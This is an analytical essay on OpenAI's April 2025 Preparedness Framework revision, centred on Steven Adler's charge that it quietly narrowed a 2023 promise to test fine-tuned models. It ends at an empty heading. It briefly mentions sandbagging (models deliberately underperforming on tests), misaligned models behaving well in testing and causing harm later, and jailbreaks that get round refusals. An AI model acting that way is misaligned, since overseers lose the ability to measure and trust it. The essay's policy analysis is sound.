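# Steven Adler's criticism of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework revision

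## The 2023 promise to test fine-tuned models, and how far OpenAI had kept it

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published policy for measuring whether its AI models could help cause a catastrophe, and for deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), took effect on 18 December 2023, and OpenAI replaced it on 15 April 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, objected that the new version left out a promise to test specially fine-tuned copies of models, and that OpenAI did not mention the omission in its list of changes. How much the omission matters depends on what the promise required and whether OpenAI had been keeping it.

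Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety and later led the deployment of GPT-4 up to its first production-style trials, he said in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He then moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led the testing of models for dangerous capabilities.

### Why a tester would fine-tune a model

Several AI labs have a policy like OpenAI's, generally called a frontier safety framework. In it, the lab names in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they would require, which can be tighter security, restricted access, or a halt to the work. Writing this down early means that the people who decide on a launch, under pressure from competitors, can be held to a rule. The lab describes its safety tests in a system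 card, a report published with the model, which is the main way for outsiders to check the tests against the policy.

Such a policy depends on accurate test scores, because the safeguards never come into force if a test underrates the model. Testers therefore try to draw out the most that a model can do, which they call capability elicitation. They may write better prompts, build "scaffolding" (software around the model that lets it run programs or try again after a mistake), or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data or tasks.

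The way testers elicit a model's abilities can change its score a lot. In late 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, examined an early copy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With simple scaffolding, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. With slightly adapted scaffolding, it matched people who had two hours for each task, as OpenAI (2024) reported in the *o1 System Card*. METR still attributed about 70% of the remaining failures to likely spurious causes, such as misuse of the tools provided, and did not regard its result as a good upper bound on o1's abilities. In the *o3-mini System Card* of 31 January, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini scored 0% on reproducing code changes by the company's own engineers. The model often called a tool that did not exist, and OpenAI suspected it was confused about the format for calling tools, so the score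 is very weak evidence of whether it could write the code.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone design a more transmissible virus. The released model will probably refuse to answer because of its safety training, so its refusal doesn't show how much virology it knows. The tester therefore uses a copy that the lab has not trained to refuse. This copy answers, but it has only the skills it gained from general training, and it may struggle with the tools or the format of the task. The tester then trains it on the task itself, using worked examples or graded attempts, and runs the test again. The new score is closer to what a capable group could achieve if it stole the model's trained parameters and did the same, though a different training method might produce a higher score.

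People easily confuse three kinds of model in this dispute.

- A task-specific test version is a copy that the developer fine-tunes to be as capable as possible at one dangerous task. The developer makes it for testing and does not release it.
- A refusal-free version almost never declines a dangerous test question, but nobody has trained it to answer such questions better. OpenAI called these models "pre-mitigation" in its system cards.
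- A fine-tuned product is a model that the lab has specialised for customers. OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, is an early version of the o3 model with further training on browsing tasks. Testing it shows how dangerous that product is. It does not show how dangerous o3 would be after training in weapon design.

### What OpenAI promised in 2023

In the 2023 framework OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or do AI research without people. It graded each kind as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons the grades and their consequences were these:

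| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. | OpenAI may deploy the model. |
| Medium | It gives experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat. | OpenAI may deploy the model. |
| High | It enables an expert to develop a new threat, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to make one. | OpenAI hardens its security against theft, and does not deploy until safeguards bring the risk back to medium. |
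| Critical | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, enables anyone to make a known one, or can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat when connected to equipment. | OpenAI develops the model further only once safeguards bring the risk back to high. Work that improves safety may go on. |

OpenAI gave each model two risk scores. The pre-mitigation score measured risk without safeguards and determined how closely OpenAI had to guard the model and which safeguards it had to build. The post-mitigation score measured risk with safeguards in place, and OpenAI could deploy a model only if this score was medium or below.

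OpenAI wanted the pre-mitigation score to reflect the "worst known case", so it promised to test both base models with well-made prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". A misuse vector is a route to harm, such as hacking or designing a pathogen, so the promise covered test versions fine-tuned for specific harmful tasks. OpenAI's reason was that fine-tuning may bring out more of a model's ability in a given risk category than other methods do.

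As written, the promise required a lot of testing. OpenAI said it would run these evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including before, during and after training. It would also run them after a major algorithmic breakthrough and whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for more efficient training methods. A tenfold increase over the previous model includes three full doublings. With four risk categories to test at each doubling, a literal reader would expect about a dozen fine-tuned copies before a single release.

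OpenAI wrote that it "will be running" these tests, without a qualifier, and Adler took that as a promise, as most readers would. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI meant it so literally. A defender could call the passage a description of method, because it appears in the description of the Scorecard, the company's running record of risk levels, and OpenAI listed what it called its "safety baselines and procedural commitments" later in the document.

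### What the public record showed

In early 2025 Adler went through AI companies' published safety reports, looking for tests of task-specific versions of their models. He set out the results, with a chart, in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. The review predates OpenAI's revision. It is not among the posts dated from 4 April to August 2025 in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, and the press was already quoting him on the same point by 11 April.

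Adler found that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions of its models, which he considered the strongest form of safety testing. He called the company's vision "truly laudable and great", but it was not clear to him from the public reports that OpenAI was following through. He argued that without such tests, companies underestimate the risks their models could pose. He wanted every leading lab to run them, and proposed intermediate improvements for labs that were unwilling or unable to.

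A commenter named Daniel, whose team began work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning at the time that the effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. He wrote that his colleagues had agreed but settled on weaker methods for the time being. Almost three years later, he was surprised and sad to find that fine-tuning was still not the norm. Another reader pointed out that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist on the day of release, because outsiders go on building better scaffolding for it. This limits what any test before release can establish, but a lab should still test the stronger versions it can make itself. One participant noted that companies sometimes have specialised versions in house and do not seem to test even those.

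Three system cards from the months before the revision bear Adler out, with some complications.

In the o1 card, from December 2024, OpenAI reported results for only one fine-tuned model, GPT-4o, which was older and weaker than o1. The test used laboratory tasks that a biologist might do on a computer, and OpenAI gave each model ten attempts at each task. Fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time on a task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. It scored 0% on both finding the genome sequence of an Ebola virus online and ordering DNA from a supplier. OpenAI did not say in its account of the test what it had fine-tuned the model on.

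Eight weeks later OpenAI printed the same three figures in the o3-mini card, again without a result for a fine-tuned copy of the new model. The refusal-free o3-mini, with a web browser and no special training for the tasks, scored 92% on both the Ebola task and the DNA order, so the old GPT-4o result was a poor guide to the newer model's worst case. On the AlphaFold task, however, fine-tuned GPT-4o was the only one of the sixteen entries to score above zero. This is weak evidence, since each figure comes from ten attempts, but it is what one would expect if fine-tuning brings out abilities that a test of the ordinary model misses.

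OpenAI did claim more than this in general terms, writing in both cards that it had tried various elicitation methods, including "custom model training, scaffolding, and prompting where relevant". It did not say where custom training had been relevant. It also used the phrase "custom post-training" without making clear whether this meant training a test version for a specific task or only the training that produces a version that doesn't refuse requests.

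The wording had narrowed by the time of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* of 25 February 2025. The corresponding sentence there mentions only "custom scaffolding and prompting where relevant", although "custom post-training" still appears in a later passage about the company's aims. OpenAI listed two evaluated models, the product as launched and a version without the added safety training. The card no longer included the fine-tuned GPT-4o or the laboratory chores. OpenAI rated deep research medium for biological and chemical threats, but several of its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would have made the rating high. A test of a fine-tuned model would have been most useful for this release, because even a modest gain from fine-tuning could change the rating and, with it, whether OpenAI could deploy the model without stronger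 safeguards.

OpenAI did caution in all three cards that its results were a lower bound, and that more fine-tuning or better scaffolding could bring out more capability. That was candid, but the 2023 promise was meant to raise that bound by testing fine-tuned models.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's answers

On 11 April 2025, four days before the revision, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and were getting days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called the haste "a recipe for disaster". OpenAI released GPT-4 before it had a Preparedness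 Framework, so the six months were never a promise, and the comparison shows a change of practice rather than a breach.

Tests for misuse, such as the development of biological weapons, need purpose-built data, fine-tuning and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done such testing only on older, less capable models, which is consistent with the system cards. Adler again praised the high bar that OpenAI had set, and added that if the company was not following through, "the public deserves to know" (quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*).

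A former member of OpenAI's technical staff complained separately about checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in training. The former employee called it bad practice to release a model that differs from the one tested.

OpenAI responded to each point. On speed, it said automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that it had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation can shorten a standard test, but it is less clear how much it helps with tests of fine-tuned models, where much of the work is assembling the data and finding the experts.

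OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released, and its system cards give this some support. It ran o1's Preparedness tests on a near-final checkpoint and said the later changes were small improvements in following formats and instructions. It ran nearly all of o3-mini's tests on the final model. But small improvements in following instructions can matter in these tests. In the o1 card, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 13% of college-level hacking challenges, compared with 25% for its predecessor, o1-preview, and attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. If a model gets better at following instructions after its last test, it may well score higher when tested again.

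According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that no standard requirement exists for fine-tuning processes, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. The lack of a standard requirement is real but irrelevant, because critics were holding OpenAI to a requirement it had written for itself. Its claim of open documentation is hard to reconcile with system cards that don't make clear where it had used custom training.

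### What outsiders could not see

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), an analysis of the new text, Zach Stein-Perlman quoted the 2023 promise in a footnote and wrote that OpenAI "ignored the 'fine-tuned' part". He gave no further evidence there, and he slightly overstated the case, because OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4o for at least one set of tests. But nothing in the cards for the models OpenAI was launching in those months contradicts him.

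The system cards cannot prove Adler right either, because OpenAI chose what to include in them. In both the o1 and o3-mini cards, it mentioned further biology tests whose results it left out, and under the 2023 framework its staff sent monthly risk reports to the company's leadership and board, not to the public. OpenAI may have fine-tuned o1 or o3-mini on dangerous tasks and not published the results. It may have regarded its refusal-free versions as fulfilling the promise. Or it may not have done the work, although it was able to. Later in 2025 it fine-tuned its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous tasks in order to test it, and METR (2025) reviewed the method. The third explanation, that OpenAI did not do the work, fits the cards and the Financial Times report best, but someone inside the company would have to confirm it.

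In the 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to having qualified, independent third parties audit its Scorecard evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the method. Such an audit could have established whether the fine-tuned versions existed. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ignored that commitment as well.

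## What the April 2025 text says about fine-tuning, and Adler's objection

Adler responded on X within a day of the framework's publication. He wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). He pointed to OpenAI's December 2023 promise to test fine-tuned versions of models, which the company had cut back.

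His posts were less hostile than that line sounds on its own. He also wrote "I'm overall happy to see the Preparedness Framework updated", and added that the revision had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required". *OpenAI says it could 'adjust' AI model safeguards* (Euronews Next, 2025) quotes him acknowledging that "people can totally disagree about whether testing finetuned models is needed" and saying it is "better for OpenAI to remove a commitment" than to keep one and not follow it. He asked only that OpenAI be "clearer about having backed off this previous commitment."

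Adler claimed that OpenAI now promises less than it did in 2023 and that it did not tell readers about the change. Either claim could be true without the other, since a company can drop a promise openly and for good reasons.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered either of Adler's claims. Business Insider got no immediate comment from the company, and no reply from its staff is known. OpenAI's documents are therefore the best guide to what it meant.

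### What OpenAI now promises to test

In section 3.1 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it first works out who might misuse a model and how. Its tests then aim to approximate everything such a person could get out of the version it plans to release. Testers run the model at its most capable settings, with the best scaffolding available at the time. They use a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may have to be a separate copy.

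The text mentions fine-tuning only in the next sentence, which says testers should fit these measures to the access they expect attackers to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Anyone who can download the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, can train the model further.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models no matter who would get access to them. It now aims in its tests for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", so whether it needs to fine-tune a model depends on how it releases that model. Adler's first claim is correct, because the promise no longer covers models that people can use only through OpenAI's services and cannot fine-tune.

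OpenAI also dropped its rule of retesting whenever effective compute doubled. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the 2023 version on the Effective Altruism Forum, had described fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities as a normal part of every round of those tests. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI ties its tests to deployments and adds a test during development if its forecasts suggest the unfinished model could already pose a severe risk.

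Some press summaries went further than the text. Euronews Next reported that OpenAI was moving to testing only models whose weights it would release. Goldman and Kahn wrote that the updated framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, without mentioning even the case of open weights. But the framework gives open weights as an example, introduced by "e.g.", and its principle that tests should match access applies to any arrangement that lets outsiders retrain a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results, can also order a "deep dive", a more thorough investigation that may include any work the group requests. This could include testing a fine-tuned copy, though OpenAI does not promise to do so.

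### One model, released in four ways

Suppose OpenAI trains a new frontier model that scores just below the High threshold in biology, the level at which a model could help people with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI first offers it through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model running on OpenAI's computers. Later, OpenAI lets those customers fine-tune the model, and then publishes the weights. Finally, it trains the model further on laboratory work and sells the result as a research assistant.

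| How OpenAI offers the model | Tests under the 2023 framework | Tests under the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| API, no fine-tuning | The base model with well-made prompts, and a task-specific test version for each route to misuse | A refusal-free version at the highest settings with the best tools, but no fine-tuned version |
| API, with customer fine-tuning | Nothing new, because the first round already included fine-tuned versions | A new round if the change makes the earlier reports out of date, with fine-tuned versions by implication |
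| Open weights | Nothing new, for the same reason | Fine-tuned versions, which OpenAI names explicitly |
| A fine-tuned product | A new round, with task-specific versions, if the extra training changed the model's abilities more than trivially | Ordinarily nothing new, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that abilities rose significantly |

The second row takes some interpretation. In section 3.2, OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" and releasing weights among the changes that can lead it to retest an existing model, under two conditions. The model must have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards do not cover, and the change must make the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". A model just below High should easily meet the first condition. The testers would then have to estimate what an attacker could do with fine-tuning access, which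 they probably could not do well without fine-tuning the model themselves.

OpenAI could dispute that reading. It runs the fine-tuning service, so it can screen customers' training data and cut off anyone who misuses the service. It cannot do either once a model's weights are public. OpenAI also lists fine-tuning access among the conditions it could vary by user as a safeguard. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

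The fourth row depends on footnote 6, where OpenAI states that a model derived from one below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". This exemption covers models made by fine-tuning, distilling (training a new model to imitate the old one) or quantizing (storing the parameters less precisely to save memory). It does not apply if OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. "Safety measures" probably includes tests as well as safeguards, because OpenAI attached the footnote to its list of what needs testing.

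This is sensible for many products. A model fine-tuned to write shorter emails doesn't need a new bioweapons test. The laboratory assistant is a harder case. OpenAI rated the original model below High without finding out how much fine-tuning would add to its capability, and the assistant keeps that rating unless somebody suspects a rise. The obvious way to find out would have been to test a version fine-tuned for the task. OpenAI might still have to test the assistant under another rule, because it promises to test any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks by itself, if it substantially advances the frontier of capability.

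One advantage of the 2025 version is that it ties testing to changes in who can do what with a model, as well as to changes in the model itself, which the 2023 version already covered. This addition would matter little if OpenAI had fine-tuned every model for testing from the start, but there is little public evidence that it did. The narrower 2025 rule could therefore lead to more testing of fine-tuned models in practice than the broad 2023 promise did.

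### Whether OpenAI disclosed the change

OpenAI put a twelve-item change log at the back of the 2025 framework. In item 6, on capability elicitation, OpenAI commits to providing "more detail" on its approach and to considering "a range of techniques" for bringing a test version close to the most capability that attackers could be expected to draw out. A reader who had not seen the 2023 framework would think this was an addition. OpenAI does not mention in any of the items that it had promised to test fine-tuned versions and now promises to do so only in some cases.

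In OpenAI's defence, it introduced the list with the words "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete. It published the new rule in the body of the framework, and item 6 contains the new standard of expected attackers. Anyone could find the difference by comparing the two versions, as Adler did.

The other items weaken this defence, because in several of them OpenAI does say what it is taking out. It is "removing terms 'low' and 'medium'", it will handle persuasion elsewhere, and it will "deprioritize safety drills". Item 9 calls one of its old testing methods "flawed". A reader who sees these removals stated openly will assume that OpenAI kept whatever it did not list. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not mention fine-tuning. Of the six improvements it lists, the one about testing concerns automated tests that can keep up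 with more frequent releases.

In his newsletter commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers, "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete." He was referring to the changelog in general and did not single out fine-tuning. His warning supports Adler's criticism of the changelog, but it is not evidence that OpenAI deliberately hid the fine-tuning change.

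OpenAI may have left the removal out of the change log by oversight. In May 2025 Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that the gap between what companies say about fine-tuned testing and what they do "doesn't have to be a malicious, malevolent thing". Speaking of system cards, he said that many people work on these documents, and some of them are mistaken or use one name for different concepts. The same explanation would fit the change log. If nobody at OpenAI still considered the 2023 sentence a promise, nobody would have thought to list its removal. OpenAI would then not have concealed the change, but it would have lost track of a safety commitment.

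Either way, item 6 falls short of disclosure, and "quietly" is a fair word for what happened. "Secretly" would not have been.

In the same interview, Adler suggested that people inside the labs push their companies either to keep their commitments or to announce prominently that they were changing them. He praised Anthropic for keeping a web page that lists its commitments, because anyone can see what counts as one. A similar page at OpenAI would have settled whether the 2023 sentence was a promise, and the removal of an entry would have been hard to miss.

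### Whether a closed model needs fine-tuned tests

Adler acknowledged that people could disagree about this, and there is a reasonable case for the narrower rule. OpenAI has given only the central argument, that tests should approximate what a realistic attacker could do. The rest of this paragraph is a reconstruction. An API customer without fine-tuning access cannot change the model's parameters, so testing a fine-tuned copy measures capabilities that this customer cannot get. If OpenAI acted on the result, it might hold back a useful model for little gain in safety. The tests are also expensive, since OpenAI would need a separate one for each of the three risk categories it now tracks. There is no standard method for fine-tuning the copy, so a low score may only mean that the testers trained it badly. A copy that is very good at designing pathogens would also be dangerous to store.

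Mowshowitz likes the idea of fitting tests to expected conditions, but he points out that such a test can clear a model only for the conditions the testers assumed. He wants OpenAI to state these assumptions, for example that a rating holds only "if you do not allow fine tuning" and only with certain safeguards and scaffolding. If one of the assumptions fails, OpenAI has to test again. Section 3.2 largely provides for this retesting when OpenAI makes the changes itself.

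It does not help with theft, which is probably the best argument on Adler's side, although the press did not quote him on it. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them as freely as if OpenAI had published them. OpenAI guards against theft with security controls, such as strict limits on which employees can access a model, but it requires the full set only for models that reach High. The tests for High may assume an attacker who does not have the weights, such as an API customer. OpenAI could therefore rate a model below High even if a thief could fine-tune it to reach High, and the full set of controls meant to stop the thief would not be mandatory. OpenAI may well apply many of them anyway. In 2023, though, the score that determined how closely OpenAI guarded a model was supposed to reflect the fine-tuned versions too.

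The lab's own use of a model is another gap. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developing powerful models and using them internally can put the public at risk before any release. METR recommends earlier testing and better forecasting rather than more tests just before launch, so this is not quite an argument for what Adler wanted. But it means that "expected access" should include the lab's own staff and systems. In the discussion under *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, one participant thought it reasonable to expect that specialised versions inside a company might outperform the ordinary model. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant agents deployed only internally if they substantially advance the frontier, but a specialised model that is not an agent could fall outside it.

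People will also learn to do more with a model after it has been tested. As in its system cards, OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, and it promises to take this uncertainty into account but doesn't explain how. Zach Stein-Perlman objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the tests are meant to find an upper bound. He argues that a lab can get one by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation. He found no such buffer in the framework. OpenAI suggests something similar, "a conservative upper bound", only for models that deliberately underperform on tests.

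Fine-tuning would be a good way to decide how large the buffer should be. If training on the task barely raises the score, a small buffer is enough, but if it doubles the score, a model that looked safely below High may not be. A lab could make one serious attempt for each generation of models, in whichever category is closest to High, and apply the result to later versions until training methods improved. Not having to fine-tune every release would meet much of the objection about cost, and it would fit OpenAI's existing plan to run quick automated tests on every model and check them with occasional deep dives.

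## OpenAI's reasons for the revision, and the dispute over its other changes

OpenAI said little about why it narrowed the fine-tuning promise, but it did explain why it rewrote the framework as a whole. In the introduction, OpenAI says that until 2025 even its most advanced models were too weak to pose a severe risk in areas such as biology and hacking, so it could rely on their limitations. It expected that to change soon and wanted safeguards ready, and preparing safeguards takes more planning than measuring a model does. It was also releasing models more often, because advances in reasoning could add new abilities with less training than before, and its tests had to keep up.

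The other two reasons are more general. More companies were building frontier models, so OpenAI wanted to share its latest thinking and argue for protective measures across the industry. After a year of work on safety frameworks, it was also more confident about which risks to prioritize. Some of what it learned came from competitors. It took the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards from Anthropic, and based its criteria for choosing risks partly on Meta's.

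The faster pace of releases best explains the lighter testing rules, although OpenAI's first reason, that its models were nearing dangerous thresholds, supports stricter ones.

### How the new version works

OpenAI limits the framework to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The risk must also be "net new", meaning nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. The harm must also be immediate, or impossible to remedy once it has begun.

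Three categories passed:

| Category | High | Critical | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make a known threat. | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle itself. | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
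| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. | It fully automates AI research, or produces a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. | Security controls |

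At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not yet specified them. Mowshowitz points out that the speed test for self-improvement would be met very late. If each model generation takes about four weeks and that pace has to last several months, OpenAI would have advanced at least three generations before the test was met.

OpenAI put five more risks into "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. They include autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

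Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs a deep dive, which can involve outside experts or laboratory studies. If the model reaches the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk.

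Stein-Perlman finds this structure more sensible than the old one, but he considers the standard for safeguards "super vague". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI does not say how sure it has to be that they do. He also finds the High threshold in biology vague, because it could mean helping one novice in ten thousand or all of them.

Both versions of the framework allowed OpenAI to release a model with dangerous underlying abilities if it judged the safeguards good enough. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after reducing the danger, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". But the old limit applied only to the post-mitigation score, which rated a model's risk with safeguards in place. OpenAI (2025) still described its limits this way that February, in an update on its voluntary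 commitments. Mowshowitz calls the new wording a "rather large retreat on the commitments" but concedes that it is "not a functional change". The old text had allowed him to hope that OpenAI would end up removing the dangerous ability itself.

### Persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 but no longer does, a change it discloses in item 4 of the change log. It says that persuasion does not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need a society-wide response. It plans to handle them through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

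Several of the experts who spoke to Goldman and Kahn disliked the downgrade of persuasion. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states.

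OpenAI could answer Radsch that these harms are real but mostly belong in its ordinary product rules. Mowshowitz is harder to answer because he argues from OpenAI's own criteria. In 2023 OpenAI defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Mowshowitz doubts that society could respond to such a model even with warning. The only technical ground he can find for excluding persuasion is that the harm is neither immediate nor irremediable. He thinks this fails because people under the model's influence might not want to stop it, and might even accept its assurance that it was not especially persuasive.

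On the other side, an AI safety researcher who asked Fortune not to name him thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation. He said that persuasion is difficult to test before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Stein-Perlman also thinks removing persuasion from the framework "seems right", although he is somewhat worried about manipulation and deception by models.

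OpenAI had a fair reason to stop tracking persuasion, which is hard to measure, but that doesn't justify leaving it out of the framework altogether, since OpenAI created the research categories partly for risks that it cannot yet measure well. Terms of service also do little to stop a model from manipulating people when no customer has asked it to. Moving persuasion to the research categories would have met most of the objections with little added burden on OpenAI.

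### Outside audits

OpenAI also dropped its 2023 promise of independent audits. It now says it will work with outside evaluators if it "deems" that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside tests of safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask independent experts for an opinion. Regular outside audits are still among the security controls for High-capability models, but an auditor might check only how well OpenAI guards a model, not how dangerous the model is.

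Stein-Perlman calls the new wording "weaker but more honest", because in his view OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. Mowshowitz sees many ways for OpenAI to get around the new wording, such as deciding against an outside evaluation, or giving the evaluators very little time and then disregarding their findings.

OpenAI gave no reason for this change and left it out of the change log, which makes it the closest parallel to the change to the fine-tuning promise. In both cases, OpenAI weakened a commitment that critics said it had not been keeping. Two such omissions are harder to explain as accidents than one would be.

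### Testing the safeguards, and dropping the drills

In item 9 of the change log, OpenAI calls its old method for producing the post-mitigation score "flawed". It simply reran its capability tests once the safeguards were in place. Stein-Perlman goes further and calls this "totally inadequate". A model that has learned to refuse plain questions about pathogens will appear safe on these tests, but an attacker will look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal.

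OpenAI now asks what each safeguard is supposed to achieve and whether it does. If OpenAI claims that users can't get dangerous help, testers might measure how much effort a skilled attacker needs to find a jailbreak. If it claims that monitoring will catch misuse in time, they would check how often the monitors miss it and how fast staff respond. OpenAI may also argue that only trustworthy customers have access, but then it has to show that a banned user can't open another account.

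Stein-Perlman considers this a real correction but has reservations. One suggested measure is how common jailbreaks were in earlier releases, which is weak evidence of what a determined team could do to a new model. He is more worried about the safeguards against misaligned models, where OpenAI seems to accept good behaviour in tests as evidence of good intentions. A model could behave well throughout testing and cause harm only rarely afterwards.

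The change to safety drills has attracted less attention. In 2023 OpenAI planned regular simulations of safety incidents and rapid responses, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. In item 10, OpenAI says it will "deprioritize" them in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack its safeguards. Red-teaming is worthwhile, but unlike a drill, it doesn't show whether staff know who can withdraw a model at short notice and whether that person can be reached. OpenAI kept an emergency "fast-track" procedure for the Safety Advisory Group, and a drill would be the obvious way to test it.

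### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The most heavily criticised passage deals with competitors. OpenAI says it could adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and the adjustment applies only to the capability area concerned. OpenAI must also

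- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

If a rival published the weights of a model that can guide novices through making a known pathogen, OpenAI might relax its identity checks for biology customers because anyone it turned away could use the rival's model. It would have to disclose the change, and it could not relax its cybersecurity safeguards for the same reason.

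Goldman and Kahn left out these conditions. They wrote that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and quoted the announcement's line that "we may adjust our requirements". The announcement's next sentence sets out the conditions. The passage does cover Critical capabilities, so their report had some basis, but a rival's release of a similar model would not be enough on its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* included one condition, that overall risk must not rise.

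Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune that the line was a sign of a coming race to the bottom and that competitive pressure, not safety, drives OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said this race was "speeding up", but he was referring to the whole industry's pursuit of AI smarter than humans.

Stein-Perlman thinks the passage is good. He does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he prefers a public promise to none, and he suggests it may make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Mowshowitz also sees some sense in it, because a public acknowledgement would expose the other lab's recklessness. He would require OpenAI to name that lab and explain what it had done. He would tighten "more protective", because two labs could each claim the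 other was reckless. Under his version, OpenAI's model could be no more capable than the rival's, its protections would have to include all of the rival's and more, and a trusted third party would check both.

The conditions answer the simplest version of the charge, because they bar OpenAI from lowering its standards to its rival's level. Standards could still fall more slowly, with the least careful developer setting the baseline and everyone else staying slightly above it, even while each company truthfully says that it adds little risk. Adler had seen something similar at OpenAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when another developer allowed a use of AI without some guardrail, OpenAI weighed that in deciding whether to allow it too.

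Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less noticed way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge that ordinary judgement publicly. It could perhaps accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without invoking the clause that drew the criticism.

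### Adler's minimum testing period

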